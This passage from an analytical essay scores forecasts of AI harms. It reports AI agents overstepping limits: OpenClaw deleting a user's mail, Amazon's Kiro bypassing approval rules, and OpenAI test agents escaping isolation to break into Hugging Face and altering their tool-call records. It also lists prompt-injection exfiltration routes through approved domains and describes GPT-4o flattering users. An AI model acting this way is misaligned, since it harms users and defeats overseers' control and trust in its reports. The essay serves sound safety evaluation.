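A more exact warning came on 16 June 2025, when Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explained the rule mentioned earlier. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. A stranger can put text in front of the model, and the model may follow that text as an instruction.
3. The agent can send data to a place where the stranger can read it.
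4. Therefore a stranger can obtain the private data.

A single tool can supply all three features. A tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read private code, publish changes, and read public problem reports, which anyone can write. An email assistant's mailbox contains private data and also lets strangers send the assistant text.

A reviewer can check most of this against a list of tools and permissions, but the claim in step 2 that the model may obey the planted text is about how models behave. Willison argues that this happens because a model receives the user's request and the web page it is reading as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell whose instructions count. He supported this with a list of attacks on 14 products between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. A reviewer can therefore apply the rule to a new product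 by looking at its design, but the rule draws on years of observing other products. It would stop holding if developers built models that never followed planted instructions. Google's security team does not expect a permanent fix. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

One of the three recent attacks was on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that researchers tricked with a specially written email. According to the security blog Hive Security, the flaw scored 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, and the attack was the first of its type on a product in use that needed no click from the victim. The case fits the rule very well, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction, because Willison already knew of it when he published and it had helped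 to support the rule.

### Later demonstrations

Only cases after 16 June 2025 can test the rule. Willison has recorded attacks on at least nine more products since then, including coding tools, web browsers and office assistants. In six of them, the developer had already restricted where the agent could send data:

| Product | Date of Willison's post | Rule on outgoing data | Gap in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
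| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | Images could load only from approved domains | One approved domain had expired, and anyone could buy it |
| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | The browser could visit only approved sites | One approved site lets anyone collect data |
| Superhuman | January 2026 | Images could load only from approved domains | One of these also hosts Google Forms, which stores what it receives |
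| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Traffic could go only to approved domains | Anthropic's own file service was approved, and attackers can have accounts there |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | Emails to the user's own inbox needed no approval | Opening one could load an outside image and leak data |
| Claude chat | July 2026 | The model could not make up web addresses | It could follow a series of links on an attacker's page |

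Someone reading only the third column might have concluded that most of these agents had no way to send data out and so were safe under the rule. That reasoning would have been valid, but it relied on an incomplete description. In at least one case, a careful reader could have found the gap, because Anthropic's developer documentation had listed previously fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses in September 2025, ten months before a researcher used them to extract a user's name, home city and employer.

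Most of the vendors fixed the flaws once researchers reported them. Some regarded the risk as already known. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, replied that connections to untrusted sources were a known danger and advised users to choose them carefully. Google listed data theft through Antigravity as a known issue that it was working on.

### Real losses

These were all demonstrations, and confirmed thefts from customers are much harder to find. Prompt injection accounted for only two of the 72 incidents with real damage in the collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues described earlier.

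In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for instructions planted on the public web to influence AI agents. Its researchers scanned Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for known attack phrases. Many of the matches were articles explaining prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove them. The remaining instructions included pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away, search engine manipulation and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek. A few directed the agent to send out private files. The researchers found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet using published research at scale, according to a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

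Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also found planted prompts on the web and describes them as a growing source of tension between AI tools and the websites they read. Site owners planted some of these prompts to keep automated readers out rather than to steal anything.

The scan covered an archive of public pages, so it excluded private email, which was the route into Copilot and Superhuman. It also left out social media, and because it searched for known phrases, it would tend to miss new ones. Even so, the scan is evidence that attackers were using these methods far less than researchers were. Willison's rule has an excellent record of predicting what researchers could demonstrate, but little confirmed support so far as a forecast of customers' losses. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, and the vendors' repairs may have prevented others. Willison also never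 predicted how many thefts there would be.

### A rule that fits most useful agents

An assistant that answers email has access to private data, reads what strangers write and sends messages. Many coding and customer-service agents also have these three features. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents have all three, that nine of these lose data to an attacker within a year, and that none of the other 100 do. A rule that predicts theft for every agent with all three features would give nine hits, 891 false alarms and no misses. The risk is 1% for a flagged agent and 0.9% for all 1,000, so a buyer learns very little about an agent's risk from knowing that it has all three features.

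Learning that an agent lacks one of the features is much more useful, because it rules out the theft altogether if the list of features is complete. Willison therefore advises removing one of them, and he thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to remove. Where that would make the agent useless, he recommends reducing the possible loss, for example by giving a coding agent passwords only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

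A buyer choosing among agents that keep all three features needs test results. Attack success rates in the contest described earlier ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Willison distrusts such figures as a measure of safety. He considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. At the contest's lowest rate of 0.5%, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 1,000. The right policy depends on how many serious attempts an agent will face. Google's scan suggests that the number was still low for most agents reading the public web in early 2026. A bank's agent may well face thousands, and a low attack success rate in testing would then offer it little protection.

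### OpenClaw and a mailbox with no attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw assistant deleted mail from her real inbox. No attacker was involved, and removing the outgoing channel would not have prevented the deletion. The assistant's permissions allowed it to delete mail, but it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

Yue had also taken more care over the assistant's instructions than many users would. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). When someone online suggested that the assistant might have had other instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces the exchange. Her main explanation is still the lost instruction, but a proactive instruction she missed could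 be another cause.

Accounts of the damage also differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Someone scoring a forecast of "lost mail" would count the first version as a harm and might count the second as a near miss.

No dated forecast of this failure seems to exist. The closest is a general warning from 2023, when Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who let an Auto-GPT-style agent read their email would probably regret it. He was right that a user would regret it, but he expected the cause to be prompt injection, which it was not. Following his warning would still have prevented the loss, because the assistant would have had no access to the mailbox.

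Testing with a trial inbox as large as the real one could have exposed the problem. The test might have needed several models and many runs, because at least one model never caused the harm when Wang, Alam and colleagues reconstructed the case.

A stronger approval rule can also fail without an attacker. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's wider access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. A forecaster who read about the two-person rule would have expected it to prevent the outage, unless they also checked whose access the agent would use.

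### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI specified that the agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity tests would be isolated from the internet. If they had been, they could not have harmed outsiders, however they behaved. But they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had already seen milder versions of this behaviour. In May, an internal team noticed agents going online without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

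People had predicted such conduct in general terms. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, points out that the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in July 2022 that models might seek rewards by exploiting weaknesses in computer security. Recent models had also broken into realistic systems in several benchmarks. Cotra named no system or date, and a benchmark score doesn't establish that a model will attack anyone. But the observations in May and June concerned OpenAI's own test agents and directly contradicted the assumption of isolation.

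Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that it was better to build weak agents early, because people would see problems gradually and could correct them. The events of May and June were the kind of early warning he hoped for, but such warnings help only if someone is willing to stop the work.

Testing can put outsiders at risk. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. The tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters off. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no known real-world harm.

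### How selective reporting distorts the count

The share of forecasts that seem to have come true depends on which forecasts people remember. Suppose commentators issue 1,000 warnings and 100 come true. If people later recall half of the warnings that came true and 2% of those that didn't, they remember 50 correct warnings and 18 incorrect ones. The warnings will seem to have been right 74% of the time, although the actual rate was 10%.

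Lists of demonstrations have a similar bias. Willison's blog collects attacks that worked. If researchers attacked ten products with all three features and succeeded against four, readers would probably hear only about the four. The nine later cases show that the rule has repeatedly identified real weaknesses, but they can't show what share of products with all three features are vulnerable.

Some harms also go unrecorded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned about a week late that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. If neither company had noticed, a forecast that the tests were safe would have been recorded as correct. After the disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs and found three incidents,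 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Without that review, nobody would have counted these incidents, which occurred in about one in 47,000 runs.

The public collections of incidents are also far from complete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared two of them, looking only at entries with "agent" in the title. One collection had 20 and the other 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. Biologists use such an overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two samples:

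*N* ≈ (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

The collections together listed 30 different incidents, so by this estimate 23 others of the same kind are missing from both. The method assumes that an incident's presence in one collection doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. If both collections depend on the same newspapers, the same events are missing from both and the true number is higher. The true number could also be lower, because an incident in both collections might have "agent" in its title in only one.

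Researchers can overlook incidents even in a collection they have searched. Wang, Zhu and colleagues identified 695 relevant incidents, then checked a random sample of 280 records their search had not selected. The sample contained 23 more relevant incidents, which implies they had missed about 230 in all.

Public reports can also present the same evidence differently. A week after Google reported few advanced attacks, *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cited Google and the security company Forcepoint for the claim that attackers were now using prompt injection against AI systems in the wild. Both descriptions can be true, because the attacks can be real but few and crude. However, someone who scored forecasts from the headline would count a warning of widespread theft as correct, which Google's data do not support.

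Even a well-known incident may be hard to score, because the company that runs the agent often holds the logs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that a customer may have to get the evidence from the company they are making a claim against. Agents can also tamper with the record. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

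Researchers' publications make prompt injection look more common than the known losses suggest, while unreported thefts and unexamined test runs make harm look rarer than it is. The scores below are therefore judgements on individual forecasts, and their totals are not reliable evidence of which method works better.

| Case | Specification | Tests or earlier use | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
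| Auto-GPT, loss of control | Internet access, approval optional | Loops and unfinished tasks | April 2023: agents nobody can shut down by the end of the year | None known | False alarm |
| Auto-GPT, short term | Same | Same | April 2023: no string of major incidents | None followed | Correct all-clear |
| Agents like Auto-GPT, significant harm | Same | Same | Mid-2023: median date of 5 May 2024 | No confirmed case by then | False alarm, though only at even odds |
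| Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw | All three trifecta features | Similar attacks on other products | None for this product; Willison's rule came afterwards | Demonstrated theft, no known victim | Not a test of the rule |
| Trifecta, demonstrated theft | All three features, sometimes despite limits on outgoing data | Attacks on 17 earlier products | June 2025: theft is possible wherever the three combine | Attacks on at least nine more products | Hit |
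| Trifecta, customers' losses | Same | Same | No number or date | Few confirmed | Undecided |
| OpenClaw deletion | Could delete; approval was only an instruction | Weeks of good work on a small inbox | None known for this cause | Assistant deleted mail | Miss |
| Hugging Face break-in | Isolated from the internet | Unauthorised internet use in May, alert in June | General warning in 2022; the tests assumed isolation | Agents broke in | Miss |
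| UK test incidents | Open internet access, some filters off | Hugging Face break-in earlier that month | None known | 19 unauthorised actions, no known harm | Near miss |

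## Harms found only in use: chat assistants and driverless cars

Most of the systems in these cases could delete files, send messages or reach other computers. A chat assistant without tools can only write text to the person using it. It would rank near the bottom of most ratings based on access and autonomy, because it has no outgoing channel for stolen data, can't touch a database and does nothing until the user types a message. Any harm depends on how the user responds, such as by believing a false answer or acting on bad advice. A list of tools and permissions doesn't cover how the user responds, so a reviewer can easily overlook this kind of harm.

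### What eight states allege about ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. Nearly all of these alleged harms require only conversation, though the states also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, which required more.

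OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers introduced in August. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), but a small number could still be talking to it for hours.

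These are allegations, and the courts will have to decide whether ChatGPT did these things and whether it caused anyone's injuries. The eight suits are also not independent pieces of evidence, because the states share the same lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints.

Even a long list of true cases would not establish how much harm a chatbot causes. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide in a year. That would be 50,000 deaths even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody, and some of those people would have talked to it about their distress. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause another 500 deaths, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics. A conversation record can show what ChatGPT told one person, but estimating its overall effect requires a comparison with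 similar people who didn't use it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of one failure in conversation. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that when a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

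The cause was in the model's training. OpenAI has a model write replies to a prompt, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

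Before the release, OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but here the person at risk was an ordinary user who wanted support.

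OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' impressions. It released the update, mainly because of the positive trial, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

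The user trial was poor evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the agreeableness that makes a sycophantic update harmful can also help it do well in a trial. Suppose 80% of good updates and 90% of sycophantic ones would win a trial. A win then multiplies the odds that an update is sycophantic by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the good result should make OpenAI slightly more worried.

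The testers were right to have doubts, but their doubts were too vague to count as a forecast of sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a release even when the metrics look good. The number of false alarms will depend on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

### Whether the design gave a warning

Of the update's design features, training on user approval gave the best reason to expect trouble:

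1. People sometimes approve of agreeable answers more than accurate ones.
2. Training on approval makes the approved answers more likely.
3. Therefore such training pushes a model towards agreeing with its users, unless another signal opposes it.

A forecaster could use this argument to predict the direction of the change but not its size. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. A forecaster who expected a crisis whenever OpenAI used such feedback might well have raised many false alarms. A better forecast would have required knowing the relative weight of each signal, and even OpenAI, which had the weights, did not foresee how the changes would combine.

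Memory and long conversations were weaker warning signs. OpenAI found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it does so broadly. It also admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up rates one reply, and a user may approve of every reply in a conversation that leaves them worse off. These features could at least have led testers to check long conversations with distressed users and memory switched on.

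OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. These discussions show that staff knew of the hazard, but they can't be counted as a correct prediction because OpenAI's account doesn't describe a forecast that this update would cause a problem. The plaintiffs in seven private lawsuits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If dated documents confirm this, somebody foresaw roughly the right harm, although the allegation seems to concern the model's original release in 2024 and not the April update.

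Replaying real conversations with the new model, as Williams and colleagues later did, might have exposed the change before release, but only if someone had thought to grade the replies for sycophancy.

### Mental-health tests and an audit of real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared published safety tests with real use for Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had an interest in the result.

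They first ran four published tests on Ash's model and on general-purpose models including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so these hardly distinguished between the models. One consists of plainly unsafe requests, and the other uses a series of reframed questions aimed at obtaining information about suicide or self-harm.

A third test, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, produced very different results. On its ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, each repeated 100 times, the share of harmful answers was 0.4% for Ash, 12% for GPT-5, 29% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for GPT-5.1. Adding "This is for a presentation" raised Ash's rate to 10% but lowered GPT-5.2's to 23%. A buyer's forecast for GPT-5.1 would therefore have depended almost entirely on which of the three tests they read.

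The remaining test measures how directly a model answers 30 questions about suicide. The GPT-5 models always gave direct answers to the questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance, so the rate alone does not measure safety.

The audit covered 20,000 randomly selected conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. Ash has two safeguards: a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources, and Ash's own model can recommend a crisis line. In the audit, a language model checked every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had missed.

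| Step | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicide risk or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from either safeguard | 3 | 0 |

Most of the fall from 576 in September to 224 in December came from a stricter threshold for review, so it doesn't show that users were safer. In September, one flag out of four was enough for review. That produced more work than the psychologists could sustain, so the December threshold was three out of four. With the December threshold, the September figure would have been 258.

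The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the model interpreted it correctly and recommended help. Testers would be unlikely to invent such a code, and testing the model alone can't show how the model and classifier compensate for each other's failures.

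### How often Ash failed

Stamatis and colleagues report three failures among the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, a rate of 0.38%. This rate is close to Ash's 0.4% on the self-harm prompts only by coincidence, because the test counted harmful answers from a bare model, while the audit counted missing crisis resources in the finished product.

The 800 also include false alarms by the judge. A more useful figure is the share of people at risk who received no help. If all 456 of the classifier's detections were genuine, 536 conversations involved risk, and the three failures are 0.56% of them. If none were genuine, only the 80 confirmed cases involved risk, and the rate is 3.75%. The true rate among the detected cases is between these two, probably nearer 0.56%.

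The judge may also have missed some cases. To check, psychologists read another 600 random conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had rated them. Six involved risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on failures is 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% could mean that half of the people at risk went without help. For the six risk cases alone, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%.

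Providing crisis resources is also an imperfect measure of safety. The audit records what Ash did, not what happened to its users afterwards. In one of the three failures, the user later wrote that the conversation had made an urge to self-harm go away. Conversely, a user who is shown a crisis number may never call it.

The audit also cannot show whether the differences between models on the third test would appear in use. It covered only Ash, and the other models ran in the tests without the safeguards a finished product might add. The audit left out eating disorders and drug use, the subjects on which Ash did worst in the third test, giving harmful answers 8% and 10% of the time.

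### Harm that builds up over many messages

A test that grades single replies can miss harm that develops over weeks. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) collects 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to serious harm. In one, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment came to believe that a chatbot was a real woman. He set out to meet her, fell on the way and later died. Many of the affectionate messages in such a relationship would look harmless when graded one at a time.

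Even if harmful replies are rare, a user is likely to receive one in a long enough conversation. One of the reported cases ran to more than 5,000 messages. If half of those came from the chatbot and 0.1% of its replies were harmful, the user would have a 92% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.999^2,500). This assumes that the replies are independent, but a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, so a false belief it has endorsed once may recur.

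To test such conversations, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5 turn the 18 cases into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. Each scenario follows a clinical model of how a condition worsens, with three to five user messages at each stage. In one, a child starts out chatting about her puppy, then calls the chatbot her secret best friend, and ends up distraught when it is unavailable. Four models replied to these messages. GPT-5-mini classified each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or making no difference, and put about 37% of replies in the worsening category.

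Three of the four models did clearly worse at the first stage, when the signs of trouble are subtle, than at the third. The fourth, a model popular for role-play, helped in only about 26% of its replies at either stage. GPT-5, the best of the four, worsened the situation in 20.8% of its replies at the first stage and 10.2% at the third. This gap between stages could help explain why models score nearly 100% on tests made up of plainly unsafe requests. Such requests resemble the later stages, so the tests miss the period when a good reply might do most to prevent a crisis. GPT-5 was weakest on addiction, including emotional dependence on a chatbot, where 71.6% of its replies helped, compared with 95.4% for depression.

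The experiment is less suited to measuring the build-up itself. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user got worse however good the replies were. The grader saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it would probably pass a reply that is kind once but harmful the fiftieth time. The grader also knew how each scenario was supposed to end, but the models did not. The test may have favoured GPT-5, because GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and a smaller version of it graded the answers.

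Like other incident collections, the 18 cases leave out similar conversations that did no harm. The simulations can identify replies that clinicians should worry about, but the 37% figure does not predict how often chatbots harm their users.

### Waymo's record on the road

The outcomes of driverless cars are much easier to count. A serious crash usually leaves a damaged car and a report, and crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo, whose robotaxis give more than half a million rides a week, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

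Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo puts the reduction at 841 injury crashes. If that is 82% of the crashes human drivers would have had, they would have had about 1,026, and Waymo's cars had about 185. These counts are far too large for chance to explain the difference.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction. It covered about 50 million driverless miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports. Applying the overall 68% reduction to San Francisco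 would have predicted about 32 crashes for every 100 by human drivers, but the actual number was 65.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of driverless freeway driving. It expands in steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Even so, its cars sometimes drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). By June 2026 they had entered such zones at least 13 times, and Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix the software (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026).

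On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo had paused its freeway rides after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did so because the cars had again entered construction zones where crews were working, despite earlier restrictions and repairs, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

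### A good average and a rare situation

Waymo's crash record is consistent with the department's decision. A count of injury crashes leaves out a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, however close it came to a worker. Even if every such entry had ended in a crash, the average crash rate would hardly have changed.

Suppose that one in every 100,000 of the 270 million miles, or 2,700 miles, ran through freeway closures. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars had injury crashes at 100 times that rate inside closures, they would have had about one there. Waymo's total would rise from 185 to 186, and its reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82.0% to 81.9%. The average is good evidence about ordinary driving because nearly all the miles were ordinary driving.

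The absence of collisions in November is also weak evidence. After three entries into a closure without a crash, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash per entry is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The department instead based its forecast on observed near misses and a visible hazard, since people work on foot in the closures beside moving traffic.

A design review could have raised the question earlier, because carrying passengers on freeways took the service to places where traffic moves fast and a closed lane may be marked only by signs and cones. This resembles granting an agent a new permission, since a record from city streets contains few of the situations that matter on freeways. But nobody could have known from the feature "drives on freeways" that the cars would go past the signs. By November 2026, Waymo had seen this failure at least 13 times and had tried to correct it.

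Those corrections also make the miles driven before them less useful as evidence. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from its record. After the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It was still developing the fix for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

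California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures, all with the repaired software and without a single entry, to show that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000. Those encounters could come from staged closures on a test track or from freeway driving with a specialist behind the wheel, which Waymo has continued during the pause, but not from rides on city streets.
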